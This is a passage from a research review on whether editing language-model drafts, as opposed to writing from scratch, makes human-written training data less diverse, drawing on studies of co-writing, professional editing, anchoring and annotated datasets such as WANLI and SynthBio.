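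This makes editors' agreement a less reliable safeguard. An editor who keeps the polite note may sincerely think it is the best advice, but perhaps partly because she has just read a fluent argument for it. Her approval is then weaker evidence than the same advice from someone who never saw the draft.

### Newer models

Text-davinci-003 dates from 2022, and later models might give more varied suggestions. Most of the newer evidence comes from models working alone, so it shows what drafts an editor would receive but not what the editor would do with them. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) likewise says that most studies compare model-written text with human-written text, and few look at text people wrote with a model's help.

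GPT-4's essays were more alike than people's in three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev (2024), described in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026). Each human-written essay added about two to eight times as much to the collective diversity of meaning as a GPT-4 essay did.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' ideas for products that college students could buy for under $50. Potential customers were more interested in buying the products GPT-4 suggested, and its ideas were seven times as likely as people's to rank in the top 10%, but they were also more alike. The team then applied several diversity measures to data from three earlier studies, and the AI ideas were again less diverse, by amounts that ranged from small to very large.

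In the same research, newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, but less varied ideas than people did. So the essay experiment may overstate how much a current model would reduce variety, though there is no sign that the problem has gone away.

People may also have been using these tools for longer than they had when Padmakumar and He collected the essays in 2023. The text that the essay writers typed themselves was as varied as ever, but their sessions took under an hour. PsyPost's *Real world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* quotes researchers who see preliminary signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI. If this holds up, annotators who edit model drafts may write less varied answers from scratch later the same day, and a company couldn't use those answers as a baseline for human writing unaffected by models.

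### A pooled estimate and a counterexample

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, collected 28 studies with 8,214 participants and expressed each result as Hedges' g:

g = (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ typical spread within the groups

The effect sizes (g) include a small correction for studies with few participants. People who worked with AI were somewhat more creative than people working alone (g = 0.27), but their ideas were less diverse (g = −0.86, 95% confidence interval −1.33 to −0.40). Researchers commonly call an effect beyond 0.8 in either direction large.

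The diversity estimate is much less solid than the total of 28 studies suggests. Only four papers, with 1,017 participants between them, measured diversity. They supplied six results, two of them from Doshi and Hauser. The results also disagreed, with about 94% of the variation between them beyond what chance would explain. Leaving out any one result still gave a clear loss, between −0.66 and −0.95, so the direction doesn't depend on a single experiment.

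The estimate may cover more than the effect of a model's help, because the title of one of the four papers, *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, suggests that it compares people to models rather than people with and without help. Holzner and colleagues also doubt that the result extends beyond GPT-4 and text-based tasks. But the essay experiment and the experiment with the deck of cards also found a loss, and neither is among the four papers, so they add independent support.

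Holzner and colleagues' diversity estimate also omits the best-known contrary result. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) did not find that AI ideas made people's ideas less diverse. Its 844 participants, nearly as many as in the four pooled papers together, were asked to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, and the AI ideas came from GPT-3.5. Holzner and colleagues included the experiment only in their comparison of human and AI creativity.

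### Published writing

If a model's help makes people write more alike, published text should show it by now. Kosch and colleagues cite Sourati and colleagues, who analysed 880,000 texts and found that writing had become more uniform and less complex while its core content stayed the same. Kosch and colleagues reach a different conclusion about one field, based on their own analysis of 14,262 papers (115.5 million words) from every meeting of CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction, between 1982 and 2026. The 2024 papers were the first for which researchers could have used ChatGPT widely.

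The variety of words within a typical paper, adjusted for length, rose by 19% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, more than between any earlier pair of consecutive three-year periods. Kosch and colleagues treat this as evidence against the claim that AI makes prose uniform.

But if every author adopts the same richer vocabulary, the papers become more alike even though each one scores higher for variety. Models may well have this effect. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* cites a 2025 finding that instruction tuning (SFT on instructions and responses) makes a model's vocabulary more varied but its sentence structure and meaning less varied.

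The CHI study also measured similarity between papers. For each year, Kosch and colleagues drew 25 papers at random, kept the first 2,000 words of each, and calculated the share of distinct four-word phrases that appeared in at least two papers. They repeated this 60 times and averaged the results. From 2009 to 2020 the average was 0.39%. It then rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in 2021–2025 and dropped back to 0.39% in 2026.

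The rise is small, and its timing doesn't fit an effect of ChatGPT. It began three conferences too early and ended when use of these tools was probably highest. In a first version of this series, phrases appeared to become less common across papers because the team had mistakenly counted the publisher's copyright notice.

Individual words show the influence of language models more clearly. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026. The 2024 increase was almost as large in papers that never mention language models, so quotations from models don't explain it. Authors may have learned to avoid the words that readers recognise as a chatbot's, while continuing to use the others.

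Papers from a growing conference give only a rough measure of whether models make writing more alike. CHI nearly tripled in size in the recent period, took in new authors, published more on AI and replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, and these changes could also affect how similar its papers are. Nobody knows which authors used a model. Kosch and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of modification by a language model in late 2024. Even a strong effect on a fifth of papers would look weak in an average over all of them.

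Researchers also start with their own results and often their own draft, which they may ask a model to polish. The ideas are then theirs and some of the wording is the model's. When someone edits a model's draft instead, the model supplies the ideas and the person changes some of the wording, so ideas could converge in training data even if they haven't in research papers.

### Why the results differ

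According to *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users. When two studies disagree, they usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

The type of model has been tested most fairly, because Padmakumar and He changed the model and kept the writers, topics and interface the same. Both models supplied about a third of the text, so the amount of model text can't explain why only the feedback-tuned one made the essays significantly more alike. The other model, GPT-3, may still have reduced diversity slightly. Its essays fell between the other two groups on most word-based measures, and a larger experiment might have found a small loss.

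The effect of suggestions depends on the task because a suggestion replaces what the person would otherwise have written. In the barking-dog calculation, help from the model made annotators agree more because their own answers were more varied than the model's. If people's unaided answers agree 60% of the time and the model's only 53%, suggestions can make the answers more varied. This might happen when most people think of the same few uses for an object, as in the task that Ashkinaze and colleagues set, but confirming it would require a breakdown of who thought of what in their experiment. People can draw more on their own experience in stories and opinion essays, so suggestions can remove more variety there.

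When a suggestion arrives seems to matter more than how long it is. A three-sentence plot shifted whole stories, while the essay writers kept their own phrasing even though a third of their text came from the model. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) cites a synthesis of this research that also concludes that the narrowing depends on where in the creative process the AI enters. A complete draft does badly on both timing and length, because it arrives before the editor has begun and supplies nearly all the text.

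Most of these experiments also gave everyone in a group the same model. Writers with different models might write less alike, and Terwiesch and colleagues got more varied ideas by pooling the output of several vendors' models. But different models' output still overlaps. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave 22 chatbots and 102 people the same verbal creativity tests, and heise online's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group* reports their conclusion that switching chatbots won't, in principle, lead people in different creative directions. A company that takes drafts from a dozen models would probably get more variety than from one model, but less than from a dozen people.

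## What do editors change in a model's draft, and what do they leave?

People who edit a model's draft mostly fix its wording and keep its content. They also leave more of the model's style than they realise, so the edited texts vary more than the raw drafts but less than what the same people write alone. The clearest measurements of style come from studies of people editing personal messages. Studies of professional editors are closer to annotation work, but they measured what the editors changed, not how varied the edited texts were.

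### Making a draft sound like yourself

Baumler and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they couldn't fit them to the results. They recruited 100 people through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and kept 81 after excluding those who didn't finish or never edited a draft. Participants picked six kinds of writing in which they cared about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows or an apology letter, and noted details to include. They wrote two of the six alone. For the other four, OpenAI's o4-mini turned their notes into drafts of about 150 words, and participants had to spend at least two minutes on each draft.

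Editing moved the model's drafts towards the participants' own styles. On tasks where participants cared most about style, it raised the draft's similarity to their unassisted writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 on LUAR's scale, where 1 means the same style, and lowered its similarity to the model's other writing from 0.73 to 0.69. Across all tasks, the shift towards their own style had an effect size of g = 0.55. The edits moved each text further towards its own editor's style than towards anyone else's, so they did more than add generic human touches. But the edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to their editors' (g = −1.43).

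The comparison between people matters more for training data. Edited texts by different people were much more alike than texts they wrote alone (g = 1.42), though less alike than the raw drafts (g = −0.69). A person's edited text even resembled other people's edited texts more than it resembled their own unassisted writing (g = 1.14).

The differences went in the same directions with a second style model, with g = 1.03 for the comparison with unassisted texts. Their size is less certain than their direction, because unassisted texts only had to reach 150 characters. If style scores are noisier for short texts, people's own writing would look more varied than it is.

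The participants didn't notice the gap. They rated their edited texts as capturing their style just as well as the texts they had written alone (g = 0.01). When asked how they would like to write similar texts in future, 58 of the 81 chose editing a draft, 20 chose writing alone and 3 chose using the draft unchanged. A company therefore can't rely on its editors to report that they have left too much of the model's style in the text.

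Annotators would probably remove less of the model's style than these participants did. Baumler and colleagues chose tasks where style matters to people and advertised a $3 bonus for keeping a consistent style, though everyone received it in the end. When participants cared somewhat less about style, editing moved the text only about half as far from the model's, 0.02 points instead of 0.04. That analysis wasn't planned in advance, but an annotator editing, for example, advice about a stranger's barking dog has even less reason to sound like herself.

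The study also provides little evidence about how editors treat a draft's ideas, because each editor had supplied some of the draft's details, unlike an annotator who receives a finished response.

### What changed and what survived

Participants added some features of human writing readily, but removed the model's favourite words and punctuation only now and then.

| Feature | In the drafts | After editing |
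|---|---|---|
| Contractions | rare | five times as many |
| Em dashes | 254 | participants removed 23% |
| "Exploring", "guiding", "understanding" | roughly 15 to 30 uses of each | participants removed each word twice |
| "Dive", "endeavor" | fewer than 10 uses of each | participants removed them all |
| Facts | based on participants' notes | participants reported corrections in about 31% of drafts |

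Editors may remove what they recognise as a chatbot's habit and overlook the rest. The word "understanding" doesn't look suspicious in any one letter, and an editor working on a single draft can't see that it recurs across many.

Other changes were personal. Participants replaced "assistance" with "help", switched to British spelling or added religious language to a eulogy. One cut a flowery tribute to someone's boundless generosity down to "an amazing man", but a few added clichés. Some edited the whole draft, while others added a few long passages. Neither approach was clearly better at making the text resemble the editor's own writing, though changing more characters tended to help.

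Some participants changed more of the draft than others. One changed about a third of an apology letter, inserting "(wrongly)" into an admission and adding a joke about causing a scene in the restaurant. An AI detector's estimated probability that a model wrote the letter fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Another participant changed only a few phrases in a set of wedding vows. They replaced "My love" with "My soon to be husband" but kept "today I stand before you grateful for every laugh". As measured by LUAR, the edited vows were slightly less like the participant's own writing than the model's draft was.

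Some of the individuality came from mistakes. One participant added two lines with a typo and no spaces after some commas, a habit also found throughout that person's unassisted writing. The lines raised the draft's similarity to that writing from 0.57 to 0.80, and correcting the errors lowered it to 0.70. Proofreading the demonstrations would remove this part of the variety, which few users would miss.

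### Professional editors

Trained writers are better at spotting a model's habits. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 people with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had each written about a third of the paragraphs, under instructions to be original and avoid clichés. The writers made 8,035 edits and sorted them into seven categories, which the team had drawn up from an earlier round of free-form comments:

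- awkward word choice and phrasing (28% of edits);
- poor sentence structure (20%);
- unnecessary or redundant exposition, such as spelling out what the reader can infer (18%);
- clichés (17%);
- purple prose, lack of specificity and detail, and inconsistent tense, which together made up the rest.

Most of these categories concern how something is written, and only a lack of specificity regularly calls for new material. Editors added little new material, as 74% of edits replaced text, 18% deleted it and 8% inserted it. Among edits that weren't deletions, 70% kept the original meaning, judged by a BERTScore similarity above 0.6. Chakrabarty and colleagues call that cut-off fuzzy because the scores don't fall into two clear groups.

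Even these editors left many of the models' habits in place. The team looked for grammatical patterns that were common in model text and rarer in the published paragraphs on which the writing prompts were based. Writers edited phrases built like "a mix of pride and" 54% of the time, but those built like "the weight of past grievances" only 27% of the time. All three models had similar habits.

Editing can add variety when writers change the same phrase in different ways. Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one of which described numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One writer shortened this to "The numbers stared back", another had the numbers "barreling over one another", and the third deleted the phrase. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that such differences prevent homogenization, but their evidence is that other writers preferred the edited paragraphs, which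 is a measure of quality, not variety. Rewriting a cliché in three ways makes the texts less alike, but they would have stayed just as alike if all three writers had deleted it.

Writers made fewer changes when they liked a draft. They made about ten edits on average to paragraphs they rated 2 out of 10, and between two and three to those they rated 10. If models' drafts get better without getting more varied, editors will have less reason to change them, and the data could become more uniform.

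The dataset closest to an assistant's training data is *Beemo*, which Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) built to test detectors of machine-written text. Ten openly available models answered 2,187 prompts from No Robots, a collection of human-written demonstrations. The prompts covered question answering, summarising, rewriting and open-ended writing. Experienced editors then checked the facts in each response and improved its style, coherence and fluency.

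The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of a response, but by the team's measurements, editors changed 70% on average. They said the limit was hard to follow and that rewriting whole sections sometimes worked better than repairing them. The edits were clearly substantial, though the exact percentage depends on how the software matches the two texts. For example, a paragraph that an editor moves can count as changed.

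Even so, Artemova and colleagues report that the core content of heavily edited responses stayed consistent. They say this while discussing a survey that 14 of the editors answered, so it is weaker evidence than a measurement. The claim fits the smaller edits in the creative-writing study.

Response length gives a rough idea of how far editors moved the drafts toward human writing. The human-written answers in No Robots averaged 153 tokens, the models' drafts 216, and the edited versions 184, about halfway between the two. For open-ended writing, where variety matters most, editing closed only a third of the gap in length.

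The selection of drafts also matters. Editors could skip drafts that needed no changes or too many, and the project discarded the skipped drafts. A company that accepts good drafts unchanged would have an average below 70%. The final dataset also excludes the worst drafts, where an editor would have had to supply her own ideas.

### How much variety can partial editing restore?

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates why edited texts can remain alike even when editors do a fair amount of work.

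Take a feature that one can count, such as contractions per hundred words. Suppose the edited text lies somewhere between the draft and what the editor would have written alone, with a for the editor's share:

edited text = (1 − a) × draft + a × writer's own habit

If drafts and habits vary independently, their variances (a standard measure of spread) combine like this:

variance of edited texts = (1 − a)² × variance between drafts + a² × variance between writers

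Let the variance be 1 between writers and 0.1 between drafts, and let editors move each draft 30% of the way towards their own habit:

0.7² × 0.1 + 0.3² × 1 = 0.049 + 0.09 = 0.139

The edited texts have about 14% of the variance of text people write alone, because the formula squares each share. When the editor's share (a) is 0.5, the variance is 0.275. At a = 0.7 it is still only 0.499, about half the variance of text people write alone.

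Very light editing (a below 0.18) could make the texts vary even less than the raw drafts, because it would dilute the differences between drafts without adding much of the editor's own style. Baumler and colleagues found that edited texts varied more than the raw drafts, so their editors either edited more heavily than this or edited in a way the formula doesn't describe.

Real editing is less uniform than the formula, since people leave some passages untouched and rewrite others completely. Suppose editors leave the feature as it is in 70% of drafts and replace it with their own habit in the other 30%. If drafts and habits have the same average, the variance is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37, nearly three times what it would be if editors moved every draft 30% of the way to their habit. Completely rewriting the feature in 30 drafts out of a hundred would therefore preserve more variety than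 lightly editing it in all hundred. Some features can't be blended at all, because their values, such as a polite note and an evening dog walk, have no average.

The editor's share also varies by feature. It was evidently high for contractions and low for the word "understanding", so no single value of a describes an edited text.

It is also doubtful that the draft is independent of the editor's own habit. In Baumler and colleagues' study, the drafts contained the editors' own details, which would make the edited texts more varied than the formula predicts. But if reading a draft changes what the editor would have written, her habit moves towards the model's. The variance between writers is then no longer 1, and the edited texts are more alike than calculated.

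### When the model edits last

An annotator might instead write her own answer and ask a chatbot to polish it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied this order with 86 essays about self-driving cars, which university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised the essay after feedback from an expert. The team gave the same first drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and used embeddings to compare how far each revision moved the essay's meaning.

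The students' revisions changed their essays slightly, in many different ways. All three models changed the essays more, and in the same direction, towards a kind of essay that no student had written. This happened even when the prompt asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. For example, one student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, added "until we can implement them efficiently".

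The models also made the essays less personal. When told to edit minimally, they cut pronoun use by 31% to 56%, whereas the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Part of this difference could be because the students were revising their own essays. A person revising someone else's essay might also have changed more than its author did.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 wrote most of the essay themselves, and their essays resembled those of people with no access to the model. The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster, and the share that took a neutral position was 69% higher than among people without access. But participants chose how much to use the model, so those with less to say about the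 topic may have relied on it more.

Small edits that change drafts in different ways are ideal for a varied set of human drafts, because they preserve the variety. If editors make such edits to a hundred similar model drafts, the texts remain similar. Having people write first avoids this only if a model doesn't then rewrite their answers.

### Why do editors leave so much?

One likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to judge things relative to a value one has already seen. An editor reading a draft considers whether its advice is good enough instead of working out what she would advise.

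Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested anchoring directly, although with grammatical labels instead of prose. Five trained students labelled 360 sentences, marking each word's part of speech and how the words depended on one another. For each sentence, one student corrected another student's labels, while two more corrected the output of two different parsers, programs that do the same labelling automatically. The students didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the labels they were correcting.

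One of the programs, the Turbo parser, matched 82% of the final labels when the students had corrected a person's work, 89% when they had corrected Turbo's own output, and 84% when they had corrected the other parser's. So the students leaned towards the output they were shown, and also towards whatever the two programs had in common. If the same holds for prose, using several models for drafts would remove only part of this bias.

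Where the versions differed, a student who hadn't worked on the sentence and didn't know where each version came from preferred the labels that had started from a person 57% to 64% of the time. So the students hadn't accepted the parsers' labels simply because they were better. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Berzak and colleagues' annotators had months of practice and had to approve or correct every word.

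For prose, the evidence on anchoring is less direct. In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, experts and non-experts wrote advertisements, and the researchers counted the clicks each one received on social media. When the model ghostwrote most of the text, it brought no significant benefit and made the experts' advertisements worse. When it only commented on what people had written, it helped the non-experts. An analysis of the texts suggested that ghostwriting did harm because of anchoring, but people in the ghostwriting and commenting groups also differed in how much they wrote themselves.

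Time pressure is just as plausible an explanation, because replacing an idea takes longer than tidying a sentence. None of these studies tested this by giving some editors less time than others. Baumler and colleagues set a minimum of two minutes per draft, while the writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study typically spent about seven minutes on a paragraph of around 200 words. Any difference between the two studies' results could equally come from the writers' training or the task.

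Pay per item would add to the pressure. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, which usually took three hours, so writers typically earned about $33 an hour. A writer who finished in half the time would have earned about $67. The team stayed in contact with the writers to keep quality up, but that may be harder in a large annotation project. None of these studies compared editors paid per item with editors paid by the hour.

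*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes two experiments that rewarded some participants for originality. These participants kept using the model but copied less of its text word for word, and their submissions were more diverse. The gain was clear in the larger experiment but not statistically significant in the smaller one. Much of it seemed to come from people's own edits, so editors can contribute more of their own when they have a reason to. Paying per item gives them a reason to leave the draft alone. A company could measure this effect by giving the same drafts to two groups of editors and paying one by the hour and the other by the item.

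## What happened when datasets were built by editing drafts?

Giving people text to edit removed some stock patterns from datasets but added new ones, and it didn't reliably produce better training data. The results depend largely on what people would have written from scratch. The evidence is indirect. The datasets cover narrow tasks such as summarising or writing test questions, and they date from 2020 to 2023. In some, the text people edited didn't come from a model.

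### What people write in an empty box

Several of these datasets are for natural language inference. Each example pairs two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and a model must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers usually show annotators a premise and ask them to write three hypotheses, one for each label.

A quick way to write a contradiction is to add "never". In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) had professional annotators write 8,500 examples from scratch. "Never" occurred 255 times in the hypotheses, 231 of them in contradictions. A model can use such habits to predict the label without the premise. One trained on the hypotheses alone was right 57.9% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing.

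In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) blame the way researchers organise this work. A small number of people write a huge number of examples, so they rely on a few strategies to save time.

Bowman and colleagues also tested two kinds of pre-filled box, with 8,500 examples each. One contained a copy of the premise, and the other a similar sentence that a search program found in Wikipedia. Annotators could edit or delete this text. One annotator turned a sentence about promoting deaf people's rights into a contradiction by changing "promote" to "demote" and cutting the ending.

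The team then trained two language models, RoBERTa and XLNet, on each dataset before training them on eight other language tasks. The last two columns give average scores on those tasks:

| Starting text | Labels guessed from the hypothesis alone | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty box | 57.9% | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Copy of the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 | 67.2 |
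| No inference training | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |

Editing made the labels much harder to guess. One likely reason is that every premise was different and came from Wikipedia, so the text annotators kept was varied human writing. They kept a lot of it. In contradictions, about 22% of the words were new when annotators edited the premise, compared with 39% when they wrote from scratch. Drafts from a single model would share that model's patterns, so keeping their text wouldn't help in the same way.

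Editing saved no time, though. Annotators took three to four minutes per prompt with either kind of box.

### Did the data train better models?

Both models performed worse when trained on either edited dataset than when trained on the dataset written from empty boxes, though the difference was small for XLNet. The order of the work makes this result more convincing, because annotators had received more feedback by the time they reached the pre-filled boxes, which should have helped the edited datasets. Bowman and colleagues conclude that an open-ended prompt encourages a useful kind of creativity, and that the stock patterns are a tolerable side effect.

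In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) used programs to pair similar sentences from news or Wikipedia, or to pair an English sentence with a machine translation of a similar foreign one. Crowdworkers labeled the pairs but wrote nothing. This is closer to curation than to editing. It was also cheaper, so the same budget bought about twice as many examples.

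The extra examples didn't help much. Averaged over nine inference tests, RoBERTa scored 56.6% after training on news examples that people wrote and 52.8% after training on paired ones. With Wikipedia text, the scores were 53.6% for written examples and 53.8% for paired ones. RoBERTa scored lowest, at 48.7%, after training on translated pairs. Vania and colleagues also found no advantage on other language tasks, and concluded that having people write examples was still the best method known.

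The pairing programs had also introduced a pattern in word overlap. When one news sentence followed from the other, the two shared 47% of their distinct words on average, compared with 22% when they contradicted each other. In the examples people wrote, the figures were 24% and 18%. A model trained on the paired sentences could therefore learn to count shared words instead of comparing meanings.

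Liu and colleagues got a much better result with examples written by GPT-3. They started from MultiNLI, a large inference dataset written by people, and picked out examples on which a model's predictions kept changing during training. They gave GPT-3 five examples with the same pattern of reasoning and asked for another. For example, a pair about a 5% chance of no defects and a 95% chance of a defect led GPT-3 to write one about 1% of seats being vacant and 99% being occupied. A program kept the half of the new examples that looked hardest, and two crowdworkers checked each one the team submitted for review.

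The resulting dataset, WANLI, has 107,885 examples, about a quarter as many as MultiNLI. Yet RoBERTa did better on all eight tests drawn from other sources when it was trained on WANLI instead of MultiNLI. Its accuracy rose from 78% to 89% on a test of misleading word overlap and from 32% to 41% on a test people wrote to fool models. It did worse only on MultiNLI's own test questions, where its accuracy fell from 90% to 80%.

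WANLI is weak evidence for editing, because crowdworkers revised only 3.54% of the examples and mostly just approved and labelled them. It also doesn't show that GPT-3 writes better examples than people do, because nobody asked people to write new examples from the same groups of five. WANLI did better than an equally large set of hard examples from MultiNLI, so the choice of starting examples can't explain the whole gain. Liu and colleagues say that testing each part of their method separately would have cost too much.

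### The patterns that came with the drafts

Human review did not remove some of the patterns specific to GPT-3's writing. The United States made up 46% of the places mentioned in WANLI, compared with 26% in MultiNLI. GPT-3 was also poor at writing contradictions, probably because most of its training text was coherent. Only 15% of the finished examples were contradictions, although the starting examples were split evenly among the three labels. Some words still predicted the label, but most of them, including "second" and "was", were not the ones that did so in MultiNLI.

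More editing might not have solved this, because crowdworkers who revised freely in early trials often brought back the familiar patterns of human writing. Liu and colleagues therefore asked for minimal changes and used a revision only if both crowdworkers had revised the example.

Despite heavier editing, traces of the drafts also remained in Yuan, Callison-Burch and colleagues' *SynthBio* (2021), a set of biographies of fictional people. A Google model helped produce a list of facts about each character, and people corrected the lists. A second model then drafted three biographies from each list. Editors removed unsupported claims, added missing facts and fixed repetitive language, spending about four minutes on each draft. They rejected 43% of the drafts as beyond repair and changed nearly all the rest.

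Some kinds of variety came from the dataset's plan. The team included eight occupations, from musician to spy, in equal numbers and sampled gender evenly. As a result, 37% of the biographies mostly used "she", compared with 12% in WikiBio, the Wikipedia dataset that *SynthBio* was meant to complement. But Western institutions and awards were still overrepresented. In one biography, for example, a Korean man served in the US military. Editors also missed inconsistent pronouns, although the team had told them to correct these.

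The share of unique two-word sequences was 0.12 in the raw drafts, 0.22 in the final edited biographies and 0.21 in WikiBio, which is human-written. These figures are not directly comparable, because the share falls as a collection grows. The drafts contained about 1.9 million words, the final biographies about half a million and the WikiBio test set about 7 million. A sample of WikiBio the size of the final biographies would almost certainly score above 0.22, which would make the edited biographies less varied than human writing by this measure.

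Discarding drafts may also account for much of the improvement. The raw drafts averaged 234 words and the final biographies 112, yet Yuan and colleagues say that editing made texts longer. Both can be true if the discarded drafts averaged around 390 words or more. Such long drafts would have had more room for repetition. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the drafts that editors kept, so the effect of editing alone is unknown.

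*SynthBio* also doesn't show the effects of training on edited biographies, because the team used them only as a test set. No one wrote biographies from the same facts without a draft for comparison.

### An experiment with and without drafts

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) made the fairest comparison, in *Models in the Loop*. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to twenty ways of writing reading-comprehension questions and collected 2,000 valid questions with each. In most of these, a worker highlighted an answer in a Wikipedia passage and could ask a model to suggest a question, then accept, edit or ignore the suggestion.

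In some versions, workers earned a bonus for each valid question that a strong question-answering model got wrong. The team ran versions without suggestions both with and without this bonus, so there are two human baselines. They then trained a new model on each set of questions and tested it on questions from other sources:

| Version | Seconds per question | Questions the strong model got wrong | Score on other sources |
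|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus, no suggestions | 57 | 0.6% | 52.0 |
| No bonus, the likeliest suggestions | 38 | 0.6% | 53.6 |
| No bonus, the hardest suggestions | 56 | 4.0% | 54.3 |
| Bonus, no suggestions | 62 | 1.9% | 58.8 |
| Bonus, with suggestions (15 versions) | 39–72 | 2.3–9.5% | 54.5–58.4 |

Suggestions slightly improved the score on other sources when there was no bonus, but with a bonus, all 15 versions with suggestions scored lower than the version without them. Workers who had a reason to be inventive apparently produced broader training data without suggestions.

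The suggestions helped with some difficult questions. On one of the hardest tests, the best version with suggestions scored 40.3, compared with 34.2 for the bonus alone. So suggestions may have made the questions harder while narrowing the range of skills they taught. The evidence for narrowing is tentative, because all 15 comparisons use the same baseline. If that set of 2,000 questions was unusually good, every version with suggestions would look worse by comparison.

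The results also depended on which suggestions workers received. The model's most likely questions saved a third of the time but were no harder than those people wrote alone. Questions that the strong model answered badly saved almost no time but led to much harder data. A company that picks drafts because they need little editing will tend to save time without getting harder data.

Bartolo and colleagues treat the share of questions that the model answers incorrectly as an indicator of diversity. This is a poor substitute for comparing the texts, since the model could answer 2,000 questions incorrectly even if they all used the same trick.

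### Crowdworkers who used a chatbot unasked

Drafts can also enter a dataset without the company's knowledge. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts for $1 each. To estimate how many had used a chatbot, they trained a classifier on human-written summaries from an earlier study and on summaries by ChatGPT. The classifier labelled between 33% and 46% of the 46 new summaries as synthetic, depending on the confidence threshold.

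Keystroke logs supported the estimate. At the stricter setting, the classifier labelled all five summaries that people had typed without pasting anything as human. But with so few summaries, the true share could have been anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger study on Prolific, estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a language model. In a second experiment with 720 workers, the estimate fell from 28% with no restrictions to 16% when workers were asked not to use a chatbot and saw the abstract as an image, which made copying harder. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 whose speed or pasted text from ChatGPT's website showed they had used it admitted doing so.

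Veselovsky and colleagues measured the summaries with Padmakumar and He's homogenization score and found 45.6% for those classed as synthetic and 27.1% for those classed as human. This gap is far larger than the one Padmakumar and He found between essays written with and without suggestions, which makes sense if many workers pasted in a whole summary. The study doesn't show how much they edited it first.

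The classifier may exaggerate the gap. It learned to recognise typical ChatGPT text, so the summaries it selected were bound to be somewhat alike. It could have put heavily edited summaries, which would be less alike, in the human group.

Some of the similarity was also desirable, because good summaries of the same abstract should mention the same main findings. The synthetic summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, and the human ones kept 31%. Discouraging chatbot use led to the same trade-off. Among summaries classed as human, those by workers directly asked not to use a chatbot kept fewer keywords.

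Hidden chatbot use makes it harder to measure the effect of drafts. If a third of the supposedly unaided writers use a chatbot, their answers will look more like edited drafts, and the comparison will understate any loss of variety. The inference and question-writing experiments don't have this problem because they predate ChatGPT.

### Why the results differ

As in the writing experiments, a draft's effect on variety depends on what people would have written without it. Many annotators working without a draft used "never" to write contradictions, so almost any other starting point made the examples less predictable.

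Drafts can help even if the model is as repetitive as the people, provided that the two have different habits. Change the earlier barking-dog calculation so that two people working alone agree 53% of the time, as two drafts do, but a person and a draft still agree only 10% of the time. If each annotator keeps the draft's answer with probability a:

chance that two annotators agree = 0.53a² + 0.10 × 2a(1 − a) + 0.53(1 − a)²

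When annotators take half their answers from drafts, agreement drops to about 32%. When they take 90% from drafts, agreement rises back to 45%, because few human answers remain to mix with the model's. In WANLI, where people left over 96% of the examples unrevised, one set of habits mostly replaced another.

The studies also measure different kinds of variety. The inference experiments tested for patterns across a whole dataset, while the score for the medical summaries compares texts on the same subject. The second measure is closer to what determines the distribution of an assistant's responses to a given prompt.

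The essay experiment could overstate how varied demonstrations written without drafts would be in a large project. Its writers produced about eight essays each, while the roughly ten annotators who wrote without drafts for Bowman and colleagues produced around 850 hypotheses each. Someone writing their five-hundredth answer for an assistant may also be relying on a template.

None of these dataset studies settles the matter, because none compared an assistant trained on edited drafts with one trained on unaided answers to the same prompts. *Beemo* has much of the material for that comparison, with both human-written answers and edited drafts for its prompts, but it was built to test detectors.

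## Does one round of training on edited drafts narrow a model's answers?

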